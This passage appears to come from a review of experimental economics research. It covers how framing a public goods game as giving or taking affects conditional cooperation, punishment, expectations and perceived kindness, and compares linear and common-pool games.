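In a simple model, cooperation declines faster when fewer players are conditional cooperators. Suppose that conditional cooperators leave the previous round's group average and that everyone else leaves nothing. If a share s of the players are conditional cooperators, each round's average is s times the one before. Starting from full cooperation at 20 tokens, the average after three rounds is 20 × 0.64³, or about 5.2 tokens, in the Give frame, where s is 0.64, and 20 × 0.42³, or about 1.5 tokens, in the Take frame, where s is 0.42.

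Real conditional cooperators usually leave a little less than a full match, and many other players leave something, especially in the Take frame. The last two columns below therefore use the fitted lines, which average over all types of players, instead of the simple rule.

| Round | Give, simple rule | Take, simple rule | Give, fitted line | Take, fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
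| 1 | 12.8 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

With the simple rule, the Give group ends up with more than three times as much as the Take group. With the fitted lines, the gap is gone by the third round, because the people who leave tokens regardless of what others do limit the decline. The changing groups in the experiment behaved more like the fitted lines, with a gap early on and none by the end. In fixed groups, where players also had strategic reasons to match, the Give pool stayed larger. The simple rule helps show why matchers matter, but it exaggerates the long-run effect of their number.

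### A thousand simulated experiments

Gächter and colleagues used their data to estimate how often small experiments would disagree merely because each recruits a different mix of people. A computer simulated 60 players in the Give frame, since 60 per frame is the median size of comparable studies. For each player, it drew one completed table and one expectation at random from the real Give data, then used the table to find how much a player with that expectation would leave. It did the same with the Take data, compared the two averages, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

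The Take frame produced less cooperation than the Give frame in 70% of these simulated experiments. In the median experiment, players in the Take frame left 89% as much as players in the Give frame, and in the middle half of experiments the figure ranged from 76% to 103%. About three in ten real experiments would show the opposite effect even if they all drew on the same population and used the same instructions.

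A statistically significant result would be much rarer than a result in the right direction. If the simulated differences follow a bell curve, a 70% success rate means the true difference is about half the standard error of a single experiment. An experiment of this size would then find a significant difference about 8% of the time, compared with 5% by chance alone. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take roughly 1,700 people in each frame. A survey such as Cox and Stoddard's, which counts how many small studies found an effect, therefore provides little evidence about whether the effect exists.

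The true difference may be larger than the simulated one, though. In the actual one-shot game the Take pool was 27% smaller, compared with 11% in the median simulation, possibly because the computer drew tables and expectations separately. The simulation would therefore miss any tendency for cooperative people to expect cooperation from others.

Gächter and colleagues take the 70% figure as a sign that the effect is systematic. But the simulations reuse the same students' answers, so they are not independent evidence that the effect is real. They show how much results would vary if the Nottingham students were typical, which replication would have to test.

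### Other people, and the same people later

Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, repeated the comparison with 703 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The two frames again differed both in what people did and in where the tokens started. In the Give frame, 80% of participants were conditional cooperators and 8% were free riders, compared with 67% and 17% in the Take frame. In a one-shot game afterwards, the pool ended up with 52% of the tokens in the Give frame and 39% in the Take frame.

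This is a strong replication, with a sample more than three times as large as Gächter and colleagues needed to detect the original effect. The Americans were more cooperative than the Nottingham students in both frames, and their gap in conditional cooperators was smaller, although that difference could be due to chance. The gap appeared again, at 51% against 34%, among the 696 new students in a later experiment on misunderstanding.

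They also invited some of the original students back after four months, and 119 took part both times. The proportions of each type hardly changed in either frame, and the gap between the frames remained. Individuals were less consistent, with 66% keeping their type in the Give frame and 59% in the Take frame, compared with the 46% and 35% expected by chance. In a separate test, 116 students filled in the table and, five months later, played an ordinary one-shot game. The most common choice was exactly the one predicted from the student's table and current expectation.

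These tables therefore predict how many people in a population will match better than they predict whether a particular person will. Matching also depends on the payoffs. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022) reports experiments with eight prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first and another responded. The payoffs varied between games but the frame did not. Few responders were conditional cooperators in all eight games, and most changed strategy from one game to another. They matched more often when defecting would gain them less or hurt the first mover more. A share such as 42% therefore describes behavior under one particular set of payoffs.

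Other researchers have found the same difference between the frames. *Understanding the Nature of Cooperation Variability* (Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, 2014) combined an internet experiment with simulations and compared giving with taking, which changes both the act and the starting place. Gächter and colleagues list it among the studies that found more conditional cooperators and fewer free riders when people give. The team shared no members with the Nottingham group, so its agreement is stronger evidence than another replication by that group would be.

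Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, also found more matching when people give, again changing the act and the starting place together. They mainly tested whether cooperation comes from gut feeling or from reflection. More time to think tended to increase free riding in the Give frame, while in the Take frame people's first impulse was more selfish and reflection made them more cooperative, but these effects were small. In both frames, people cooperated mainly because of their willingness to match others, combined with what they expected others to do.

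### When one player goes first

Someone who holds back before the others have agreed to sets an example and has to hope that they follow. Frackenpohl, Hillenbrand and Kube (2015), in *Leadership effectiveness and institutional frames*, studied public goods games in which a leader decides first and the others respond. They compared giving with taking, so both the act and the starting place changed. They also call the Give version positive and the Take version negative, so the externality wording may have changed too.

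Leaders left less in the pool in the Take frame, and followers' choices tracked the leader's less closely. Some followers' types also depended on the frame, as in the simultaneous games. Leading by example was therefore less effective in the Take frame, whether people played once or repeatedly.

Leaders may sacrifice less under taking because they expect followers to respond weakly. The smaller sacrifice then gives followers less to match. *Peer Punishment in Repeated Isomorphic Give and Take Social Dilemmas* (Ramalingam, Morales and Walker, 2018) reviews a 2013 study by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Cooperation was significantly lower under taking when players moved one after another, but not when everyone chose at the same time.

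None of these studies of matching disagrees about the direction of the effect. The record on average contributions is much more mixed.

### Paying to punish

Besides matching what others do, group members can punish those who fail to cooperate. Punishment can be aimed at one person, whereas withdrawing cooperation hurts every other member of the group. In the fourth Nottingham setting, players saw what each of the others had left in the pool and could then assign each of them up to 5 punishment points. Each punishment point reduced the punisher's earnings by 1 point and the target's by 3.

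The 172 students in this setting showed the usual pattern of types, with 57% conditional cooperators in the Give frame and 33% in the Take frame. Even so, the possibility of punishment made cooperation similar in the two frames.

| Average pool over 27 rounds | Give frame | Take frame |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups without punishment | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| Fixed groups with punishment | 44.1 | 43.1 |

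In the Take frame, part of the effect appeared in the first round, before anyone had paid a fine. Groups facing possible punishment left 42.4 tokens in the pool that round, compared with 27.7 in groups without punishment. In the Give frame, possible punishment increased the pool only in later rounds.

Students punished more harshly in the Take frame. For each token by which someone's effective contribution fell short of the punisher's, the punisher assigned an average of 0.117 punishment points in the Take frame and 0.072 in the Give frame. A player who left 10 tokens less than the punisher could expect to lose about 3.5 points to that punisher in the Take frame and 2.2 in the Give frame. The average student punished somebody in about 8 of the 27 rounds in the Take frame and 7 in the Give frame, so the difference was in the size of the fines.

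Fines also had more effect on their recipients in the Take frame. Among players who had contributed less than the others' average, each point received was associated with an increase in the next round's contribution of about 1.2 tokens in the Take frame and 0.6 in the Give frame. Free riders, identified by their tables, punished low contributors about as harshly as conditional cooperators did, so they were willing to pay to make others cooperate even though they would not match others voluntarily.

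Gächter and colleagues considered whether cooperation decayed faster in the Take frame because players who could not fine one another punished more there by cutting their own contributions. But players who had contributed one token more than the others cut back more in the Give frame, by about 0.71 tokens compared with 0.55 in the Take frame. Players also raised their contributions more in the Give frame when the others had contributed more than they had. In both frames, the cuts were much larger than the increases.

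The experiment provides much better evidence that punishment greatly raises cooperation in both frames than that it closes the gap between them. With punishment, the frames differed by 0.9 tokens, but groups varied so much that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +16, so the gap could still be as large as the 6 tokens seen without punishment.

### Does taking always bring harsher punishment?

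In 2011, Cubitt, Drouvelis and Gächter tested whether the frame affected punishment in a one-shot game. They varied whether people gave or took and where the money started, but kept the wording positive. The frame made no significant difference to contributions or punishment. They had some reason to expect harsher punishment in the Give frame, because respondents in a related survey judged people more harshly for failing to give than for taking.

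In a one-shot game, players can fine someone to express anger, but not to change what that person does next. When a group stays together, players may also punish to protect their future earnings. This could explain why Gächter and colleagues found a difference in fixed groups and the earlier experiment found none, but neither experiment directly compared one-shot and repeated punishment.

Ramalingam and colleagues ran a repeated version with 188 students at the University of East Anglia. Groups of four stayed together for 30 rounds, with 20 tokens per player and a return of 0.5. In both frames, the instructions stressed the benefit of leaving tokens in the pool, so the frames differed mainly in whether players gave or took and in where the tokens started. Nobody could punish in the first ten rounds. In the last 20, half of the groups could punish, at the same cost of 1 token to remove 3.

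Their theory gives a reason to expect more punishment under taking. It starts from a standard model in which people dislike unequal earnings. Let α be how much a player dislikes earning less than others, and β how much she dislikes earning more. In a group of n players, of whom m are willing to punish, it is worth punishing a free rider when the cost of removing one token is below

α ÷ [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (m − 1)(α + β)].

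In this experiment n is 4 and the cost is one third of a token. A lone punisher can never meet the condition. With two punishers, α must exceed 3 − β; with three, 1.5 − β; and with four, 1 − β. People who would not punish alone may therefore punish when others do. Ramalingam and colleagues assume that taking seems less generous than an equivalent failure to give, and that this raises α. If so, more people become punishers.

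The model also predicts that each punisher will spend less when there are more punishers. Suppose someone leaves 12 tokens less than the punishers do. Two punishers would each spend 2.4 tokens to remove 7.2 from the target, which leaves all three with equal earnings. Three punishers would each spend only 1.5 tokens to remove 4.5, and the target's total loss would fall slightly, from 14.4 to 13.5 tokens. Low contributors should therefore be punished more often in the Take frame, but lose slightly less each time.

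Only the first prediction held up. As a player's shortfall grew, the chance of punishment rose faster in the Take frame, and more group members punished the lowest contributor. The amount of punishment did not differ significantly between frames. In Nottingham, by contrast, fines were larger in the Take frame but punishment was no more frequent. Across these experiments, people enforced cooperation at least as strongly under taking, though in different ways.

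These are the average results per group and round over the last 20 rounds, in tokens:

| | Pool | Group earnings after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Give, no punishment | 41.9 | 121.9 |
| Give, with punishment | 63.1 | 126.3 |
| Take, no punishment | 30.1 | 110.1 |
| Take, with punishment | 69.2 | 135.4 |

A group would earn 80 tokens if nobody cooperated and 160 if everyone did. Without punishment, the Give and Take pools differed by 12 tokens. This gap is not significant when each group is treated as one observation, but it is when Ramalingam and colleagues control for what each group left in the pool in the previous round. Punishment significantly raised the pool in both frames, but it significantly raised earnings only in the Take frame, because in the Give frame the fines and the cost of imposing them used up most of the gain.

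Ramalingam and colleagues report that punishment raises both contributions and earnings significantly more under taking than under giving. But they calculate each gain by subtracting the average of the groups without punishment, and their test ignores the uncertainty in that average, which comes from only 11 or 12 very different groups. When that uncertainty is included, the extra gain under taking is about 18 tokens for the pool (interval roughly −4 to +40) and 21 tokens for earnings (roughly −7 to +48). It is still more likely than not that punishment helps more under taking, which fits what Alsobay and colleagues found online when players could leave any amount. The Nottingham experiment adds little on this point, since punishment raised the pool there by 33 tokens in the Take frame and 27 in the Give frame, a difference smaller than its standard error.

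## Tests of why taking weakens reciprocity

The Nottingham students matched the others less in the Take frame, even though the payoffs were identical and each row of the table fixed how much the others left. The gap in the tables therefore cannot come from different incentives or different guesses about the others, although guesses may well matter in ordinary play. Researchers have investigated whether the cause is confusion about the game, expectations, how kind the same behaviour looks, or people's sense of who owns the tokens.

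### Confusion about the incentives

Researchers can misclassify a selfish player as a conditional cooperator if she misunderstands the payoffs. Suppose she wrongly believes that she earns the most by leaving more tokens when the others leave more. She will then write rising numbers in her table purely to make money. If this misunderstanding is more common when people give, the Give frame will seem to produce more reciprocity than it does.

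Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017) tested this idea in *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, with a representative sample of 2,042 Danes. They compared giving with taking, so both the act and the starting place changed. At the end of the experiment, they asked people how someone with a particular goal should play. In the Give frame 51% made a mistake, compared with 41% in the Take frame. Cooperation preferences differed significantly between the frames, but the difference was no longer significant once they excluded everyone who had misunderstood.

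Gächter and colleagues asked similar questions in their 2022 work, but before students filled in the table. The 696 students first had to get ten standard control questions right. They then answered eight more, earning 10 pence for each correct answer. Four were about payoffs, such as what a player earns by leaving nothing while the others leave everything. The other four asked what a person should do to make as much money as possible, either for herself or for the group. Whatever the others do, she should leave nothing to earn the most for herself and everything to earn the most for the group.

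| Students left out of the comparison | Share left out, Give | Share left out, Take | Conditional cooperators among the rest, Give | Conditional cooperators among the rest, Take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 51% | 34% |
| Any mistake about payoffs | 22% | 13% | 49% | 34% |
| Any mistake about goals | 37% | 29% | 45% | 35% |
| Thought a selfish player should leave more when others do | 13% | 5% | 46% | 34% |

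Mistakes were again more common in the Give frame, and many of those who made them were conditional cooperators. Of the conditional cooperators in that frame, 20% thought a selfish player should leave more when others do, compared with 3% in the Take frame. Excluding confused students therefore lowers the share of conditional cooperators in the Give frame but barely changes it in the Take frame. The gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to between 10 and 15, depending on the test, so confusion accounts for at most 7 points of it. The gap in free riders stays at 10 to 12 points throughout. The remaining differences are significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the smallest runs from just above zero to almost 20 points.

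The timing of the questions is one possible reason the gap survived in Nottingham but not in Denmark. When questioned after playing, people who matched others out of goodwill may defend their choice as the sensible way to make money. If so, the Danish test would have excluded some genuine conditional cooperators. But asking beforehand can change how people play. In both frames, free riders were 10 or 11 percentage points more common in this experiment than in the 2017 one. The extra questions may have cleared up mistakes or made students think harder about money. The shift was about the same in each frame, though, so it probably did not create the gap.

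The Danes also made more mistakes than the students, so confusion could explain more of their behaviour. A small sample is a less likely reason. If the Danish sample was split evenly between the frames, about 1,100 people would remain after the exclusions, compared with 463 in the closest Nottingham test.

Both teams face a further problem. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but removing 37% of one and 29% of the other may undo that. If people who struggle with such questions also tend to be generous, removing more of them from the Give frame makes the gap look too small. Confusion probably explains some of the gap. It might explain most of it in the general public, but it is a poor explanation of the gap among students who had just shown that they understood the game.

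### What people expect from others

Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, proposed that frames work by changing beliefs. If a frame leads a person to expect others to cooperate, that person may want to cooperate too, without any confusion or change in character. They tested this with 255 participants in Bonn, who played once in groups of three. Each player controlled 20 tokens, and each token in the pool paid every member half a token. The experimenters varied whether players gave tokens to the pool or took them from it, which changed both the act and where the tokens started. Separately, they called the game either "the experiment" or "the community experiment".

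After choosing, players guessed what the other two had left and what the other two had guessed. An exactly correct answer to either question earned €20.

| Average per player, in tokens | Give frame | Take frame |
|---|---|---|
| Expected others to leave | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| Thought others expected them to leave | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| Actually left | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The frame changed expectations more than behaviour. Both differences in expectations are highly significant, while the difference in what people left is marginally significant (p = 0.065).

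Dufwenberg and colleagues also estimated how many more tokens players left for each extra token they expected the others to leave on average. With the neutral name, they left 0.74 more in the Give frame and 0.75 more in the Take frame. At these slopes, a drop of 2.7 tokens in expectations would reduce contributions by about 2 tokens, more than they actually fell. On this rough calculation, expectations alone could account for the lower cooperation under taking. With the community name, however, the slope fell from 0.97 in the Give frame to 0.37 in the Take frame. The evidence on whether taking weakens the response to expected cooperation is therefore mixed, and the neutral slopes are too imprecise to rule out a drop like the one in Nottingham.

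The community name unexpectedly lowered both expectations and contributions in Bonn, perhaps because the German word *Gemeinschaft* has some unpleasant associations. The team repeated the Give version with 48 students at St. Gallen, a small Swiss university with a strong sense of community. Under the neutral name they behaved much like the Bonn students, but under the community name they expected more from one another and contributed more. The same word can evidently raise or lower cooperation, depending on what people associate with it.

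These experiments show that beliefs and choices are correlated, but not that beliefs cause choices. Players guessed what others had done after making their own choices, and people often assume that others are like themselves, so a player who had just taken everything might guess that the others had too.

Another test removes the other players' choices. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, reasoned that if a frame works through expectations, it should matter less when nobody else has a decision to make. Their prisoner's dilemma gave each of two players 100 tokens. In the giving version, each could transfer tokens to the other, and the experimenters doubled whatever was transferred. In the taking version, each could transfer tokens from the other's account to their own, and the experimenters doubled whatever was left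 in the other's account. In both versions, full cooperation paid 200 tokens each and full selfishness paid 100 each. Both versions used neutral wording and started the tokens in private accounts, with no common pool.

Cooperation among the 106 players was more than twice as high in the giving version, and players also expected more cooperation. In the matching dictator game, with 48 dictators in each version, the frame had no detectable effect on generosity or expectations. Goerg and colleagues take this as support for the view that frames change beliefs but not preferences, though they acknowledge that they cannot establish from their data that beliefs drive the effect.

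The dictator experiment's null result is weak evidence that the frame has no effect in dictator games. In Flage's meta-analysis, dictators left recipients about 35.5% of the money when taking and 27.5% when giving, and an experiment with 48 dictators per version has only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of that size. The meta-analysis also makes the contrast between dictator games and group games larger, since taking appears to increase generosity when one person decides alone and reduce cooperation when several people decide together.

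The other reason is that a dictator has no cooperation to reciprocate. If taking made people less willing to return cooperation, the effect would also appear in the prisoner's dilemma and disappear in the dictator game. The comparison is good evidence that strategic interaction matters, but it cannot distinguish lower expectations from weaker reciprocity.

The tables can separate them because they hold the others' behaviour constant. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) used tables like these to study the effect of a game's name. In the experiment, 188 people in Zurich played a game called the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or just the Game. The instructions were otherwise the same, so none of the three dimensions of the frame changed. People contributed more over ten rounds under the Community name than under the Wall Street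 name, but the name did not affect how they filled in the table. In 2012, Ellingsen and colleagues similarly found that a label affected behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma when players moved at the same time, but not when the second player saw the first player's move.

Labels therefore seem to work mainly through expectations. Giving and taking also change expectations, but they change the completed tables as well. The followers described in the last section could see what their leaders had done, yet they responded less to them under taking. Expectations can explain much of what happens when players choose without knowing what the others will do, but not why people match less under taking when they do know.

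### How kind the same behaviour looks

If people return kindness with kindness, they may match others less under taking because they see the others' behaviour as less kind. Gächter and colleagues tested this by describing one of the two games to 185 students and 401 American online workers, none of whom had played it. Respondents rated how kind the other three players would be if they left an average of 0, 10 or 20 tokens, on a scale from −100 (very unkind) to +100 (very kind).

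People found leaving all 20 tokens or 10 tokens in the pool kinder in the Give frame than in the Take frame. But they found contributing nothing less kind than withdrawing everything, even though both leave the pool empty. These differences were significant in both samples, except that the difference for leaving all 20 tokens was marginal among the online workers (p = 0.062).

Perceived kindness therefore changes more between full selfishness and full cooperation when people give than when they take. This fits the completed tables, where the fitted lines for the two frames cross. A general dislike of taking or a general increase in selfishness would not make the lines cross.

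Confusion does not seem to explain the ratings. After playing, 200 of the students in the misunderstanding experiment also rated kindness, and the pattern was similar with or without those who had made mistakes. The link between kindness and matching is less certain. In the surveys, average ratings and average matching differ between the frames in the same way, but some third difference in how people see the game could cause both. A stronger test would change how kind an act looks while keeping the frame constant.

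Moral judgments show a related pattern. In *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas*, Cubitt, Drouvelis and colleagues (2010) asked 538 Nottingham students to judge a fictional free rider. In the story, two players each had 20 tokens to allocate, and each token in a joint project paid both players £0.75. The free rider always left nothing in the project, while the other player left 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens. Students rated the free rider's morality from −50 to +50. The researchers varied whether the players gave or took tokens, which again changed both the act and where the tokens began. They also varied whether the free rider decided at the same time as the other player or after seeing that player's choice.

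Students judged it worse to give nothing than to withdraw everything. They also tended to judge the free rider more harshly when the other player had left more. When the free rider moved second, condemnation rose with the other player's cooperation in 88% of students' ratings in the Give frame and 77% in the Take frame. Failing to return someone's cooperation seems to attract less blame when cooperation means not taking. On average, students approved of free riding only when the free rider had already seen the other player leave nothing.

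Cubitt and colleagues had expected the opposite result. Withdrawing tokens imposes a loss on the other player, whereas failing to contribute only denies a gain, and people usually mind losses more than missed gains of the same size. They suggest that students may see the 20 tokens in the Give frame as a gift that the player ought to share. They also suggest that, in the Take frame, students may think players have to fend for themselves, or may be less sure who is responsible for the project. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

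The students who made these judgments had no money at stake, so the results may not apply to people inside a dilemma. Players in the fixed Nottingham groups fined low contributors *more* heavily in the Take frame. An act that looks less blameworthy to an observer can still anger its victims or give them more reason to protect the pool.

### Why most theories predict no gap

Most economic theories of why people sacrifice money for others can explain conditional cooperation. Gächter and colleagues point out that these theories are much less able to explain why conditional cooperation depends on the frame.

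Inequity aversion, the simplest case, predicts the same choice in either frame because it depends only on final payoffs. Suppose three players in the four-player game each leave x tokens and the fourth leaves a smaller number, a. She earns x − a more points than each of them. Leaving one more token lowers her payoff by 0.6 points and narrows the difference by 1 point. She therefore matches the others if β, her dislike of being ahead, is above 0.6 and leaves nothing if it is below.

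Theories of reciprocity are more promising, because they take account of how kind the others are. In the version that Dufwenberg and colleagues applied to their three-player game, a player who leaves a tokens gets a utility of

20 − a + ½ × (total in the pool) + Y × (a − 10) × (b − 20).

Here b is the total she believes the other two will leave, and Y is how much she cares about reciprocity. The 10 is the midpoint between the least and the most a player can leave. Leaving more counts as kind, and leaving less as unkind. Each extra token she leaves changes her utility by −½ + Y × (b − 20). If the others leave 15 tokens each, b is 30, and she should leave everything as long as Y is above 0.05. If they leave 10 or fewer each, she should leave nothing, however much she cares about reciprocity.

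Players can leave anything from 0 to 20 tokens in both frames, so the midpoint is always 10. Each row of the table also fixes b, so the formula gives the same result for giving and taking. It also implies that people should rate the same effective contribution as equally kind in both frames, which the surveys contradict.

In the guilt model, a player loses γ units of utility for every token by which she falls short of what she thinks the others expect from her. An extra token costs her half a token in the three-player game, so she meets their expectations if γ is above ½. The table does not fix these expectations, so players could match less in the Take frame if they thought that others expected less matching there. Players in Bonn did think that others expected less of them when taking. But the model does not explain why expectations would differ between the frames, and the Bonn players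 reported what they thought others expected in ordinary play, not what they thought others would expect after cooperating themselves.

In surveys of 347 students and 402 American online workers, Gächter and colleagues found that people did not feel guiltier about free riding on others' cooperation in the Give frame than in the Take frame. This counts against the idea that stronger guilt makes people match others' cooperation more when giving, although the guilt people report afterwards may differ from the guilt they anticipate when they choose.

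A theorist could make any of these models fit the data by assuming that β, Y or γ is smaller when people take, but the model would then assume the difference it was meant to explain.

### The choice of status quo

In 2008, James Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj proposed a theory called revealed altruism that gives a reason for the gap. Its two main assumptions are that people become more altruistic towards someone who has treated them more generously, and that this response is stronger when the generous act changes the status quo than when it preserves it. The second assumption, known as Axiom S, draws on evidence that people react more strongly to what others do than to what they leave undone.

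To apply the theory, suppose the status quo is the pool as the players first find it, and each of the other three players leaves 10 tokens there. In the Give frame, they have added 30 tokens to an empty pool, which raises the fourth player's earnings by 12 points. In the Take frame, they have removed 30 tokens from a full pool, which lowers her earnings by 12 points. Their effective contribution is 30 tokens in either frame, and she faces the same options, but they have improved on her starting position only in the Give frame. The theory therefore predicts that she will be less altruistic towards them in the Take frame, where even leaving all their tokens in the pool would only preserve the status quo.

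This prediction matches the shortage of conditional cooperators under taking, and Gächter and colleagues judge that revealed altruism comes closest to explaining their results. But the theory does not fit the kindness ratings well. In its original form, the frame does not affect how generous an act looks. If Axiom S were extended so that it did, every effective contribution, including zero, should look more generous in the Give frame, but people rated zero as less kind there. The completed tables are also hard to reconcile with the theory. When the others left nothing, students on average left more in the Take frame, whereas the theory predicts less altruism towards people who have just emptied the pool.

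The prediction also depends on what players regard as the status quo, which the experimenter cannot dictate. If they compare the outcome with the money they had when they entered the laboratory, before the experimenter placed any tokens, the theory predicts no difference between the frames, as Gächter and colleagues acknowledge. The status quo is more ambiguous outside the laboratory. A fishing fleet that halves its catch has made a generous change if the status quo is last year's catch, but is still depleting the stock if the status quo is an untouched sea.

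Starting positions also matter in Cox, Sadiraj and Tang's theory of morally monotonic choice, in which people judge their options against a moral reference point that depends on what each person began with and on how badly each could end up. Removing options can therefore change behaviour, even if nobody would have chosen them. That might help explain why many more of the Hamburg students added tokens to a part-full pool when they could only add than when they could also withdraw. The difference is puzzling because one would expect a student who wanted to withdraw to leave the pool alone when withdrawals were impossible. Expectations are a rival explanation, since students who could only add also knew that nobody else could withdraw.

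### Ownership and attention

The psychologists van Dijk and Wilke offered two ideas that do not require a theory of kindness. One is that frames affect whether people think of the tokens as their own or the group's. Players might feel free to keep private tokens but feel that everyone should protect tokens in a pool. On its own, this would tend to make people more cooperative in the taking frame.

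Dictator games provide some evidence that ownership matters. Flage found that dictators take less from recipients who have earned their money, and that the difference between giving and taking is larger when participants have earned what they are dividing. Respect for other people's property could explain why dictators are more generous when the game is framed as taking. But in Goerg and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, players who could take from another person's private account cooperated less than half as much as those who could give, so something else outweighed any respect for property. Each player knew that the other could take from them too, and may have taken in anticipation of that or because they expected restraint to go unrewarded.

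Van Dijk and Wilke also suggest that people focus on whatever the experimenter asks them to decide. Someone deciding how much to give thinks about the contribution, while someone deciding how much to take thinks about what she will end up with. Dufwenberg and colleagues consider their results consistent with this. But a shift in attention does not by itself imply weaker matching, because when each player controls 20 tokens, a player who matches the others' contributions also matches their withdrawals. The shift would explain the gap only if taking also made people care more about their own earnings or less about everyone else's.

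Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2019), in *An exploration of the motivational basis of take-some and give-some games*, tested a version of that claim. They expected selfish motives to matter more when people take and prosocial motives more when people give. In their first experiment, 178 Belgian students played eight four-player games in which they took from a pool, then eight in which they contributed to one, so both the act and where the resources started changed between the two sets. A week later, the students completed questionnaires about traits such as greed, competitiveness, fairness and altruism.

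| Correlation with cooperation | Taking from a pool | Contributing to a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish traits | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Prosocial traits | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The differences are in the expected direction but small, and Haesevoets and colleagues conclude that these motives explain little of the difference between the two games. They reached the same conclusion for games with several players in a second experiment, where they asked about motives right after each game. In two-player games where only one person decides, prosocial motives were more closely related to giving than to taking.

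The students in the first experiment left 164 of 240 tokens in the pool when taking but contributed only 125 when giving, so they cooperated more when taking. That result is hard to interpret because everyone played the taking games first. Students may have become more selfish with practice, even without learning what the others had done, or felt they had already done their share. They had also seen both versions of the game, whereas participants in most of the experiments above knew only one.

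## Thresholds, depletable resources, unequal power and rules

In a linear game, a selfish player's best choice is the same whatever the others do. In many real dilemmas, though, other people's choices change what a player gains by cooperating, quite apart from any wish to reciprocate. A day's fishing pays unusually well if every other boat stays in harbour, and the last payment a village needs to repair its irrigation channel is worth a lot even to a selfish villager. The effect of a frame may change too in such dilemmas.

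### When restraint by others makes taking pay more

Isaksen, Brekke and Richter compared three games with 312 students at the University of Oslo. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and in each round every player divided 60 tokens between a cooperative account and a selfish one. The games differed only in the wording of the externality.

One game was linear, with a return of 0.5. Another was a public goods game in which each extra token in the group account helps everyone, but by less and less. A player who puts in g tokens, when the group's total is G, earns

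400 × (60 − g) + 80g + (480 − G) × G + 400 units.

The remaining game had a common-pool resource. A player who extracts e tokens, when the group extracts E in total, earns

40 × (60 − e) + (240 − E) × e units,

so each extracted token pays less as the group extracts more.

In the non-linear game, a further token in the group account raises a player's own earnings only while the group's total is below 80. Every token that the others add is one that she no longer has a selfish reason to add. In the common-pool game, she earns most by extracting half of whatever remains when she subtracts the others' extraction from 200. These are the selfish best responses, counted in tokens that she puts in the group account or refrains from extracting:

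| What each of the other three puts in or leaves | Linear game | Non-linear game | Common-pool game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 35 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Economists call choices strategic substitutes when a player has more reason to do less of something as others do more of it. Reciprocity gives her a reason to do more. In the common-pool game, the group does best if everyone leaves 35 tokens. If the others leave only 20 each, a player who leaves 35 earns 225 units less than she could have, or about $1.40. If the others leave 35 each, matching them costs her 1,400 units, or almost $9. A conditional cooperator therefore gives up the most money by showing restraint when others do too, which is when she most wants to show it. In the linear game, putting in 35 tokens costs 700 units whatever the others do.

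A common-pool resource also has rivalry. When one player extracts one token fewer, every token that the others extract pays one unit more. Someone extracting 50 tokens gains 50 units from this, while someone extracting 10 gains only 10, so the player who extracts the most benefits most. Public goods games lack this rivalry, even in the Take frame, because whatever players leave in the pool pays everyone equally. Isaksen and colleagues cite Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud, who showed in 2006 that a public goods game cannot represent the rivalry in a common-pool game.

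To compare the games, Isaksen and colleagues scored cooperation on a scale where 0% is what selfish players would do in equilibrium and 100% is what would be best for the group.

| Game | Groups | Wording stresses benefit | Wording stresses harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27 | 46% | 26% |
| Non-linear | 12 | 21% | 18% |
| Common-pool | 39 | −3% | −13% |

The wording effect is significant in the linear game and far from significant in the non-linear one. In the common-pool game, the tests conflict, with p-values of 0.049 and 0.12, and the gap appears only from the fourth round. The negative scores mean that people extracted even more than selfish players would have in equilibrium, so positive wording did not prevent overuse.

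It is less certain that the wording effect disappears in the other two games. Based on the reported standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of harm wording runs from about −30 to +24 points in the non-linear game and from −23 to +3 in the common-pool game. Both intervals include the drop of about 20 points in the linear game. But the full scale covers 60 tokens in the linear game and only 30 and 15 in the others. Harm wording reduced cooperation by about 12 tokens per player in the linear game, and a drop of that many tokens lies outside both intervals. The effect on behaviour was therefore probably smaller in the other games, but perhaps not smaller relative to the cooperation that was possible.

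The players' responses to one another fit the substitutes explanation fairly well. In the linear game, people contributed more after others had contributed more. In the non-linear game they showed no clear response, and in the common-pool game they left less two rounds after others had begun to leave more.

Isaksen and colleagues think the wording works through expectations. When people want to match one another, a group can settle into either high or low cooperation, and friendly wording may lead it to the better outcome. When others' cooperation makes selfishness more profitable, high cooperation is harder to sustain, so there may be no better outcome for the wording to lead people to. Andreoni's warm glow, by contrast, should have raised cooperation in all three games.

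They also discuss a 1999 experiment by Willinger and Ziegelmeyer that did find a wording effect with non-linear payoffs. In that game only the private account's returns were non-linear, so the others' choices did not change which choice earned the most. Together, the two experiments suggest that the effect of wording depends on whether a player's best choice depends on what others do, not on whether payoffs are non-linear. This possibility is discouraging for a pledge that depends on rivals' conduct, since a rival who keeps the pledge may make breaking it more profitable.

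### Too much faith in the others

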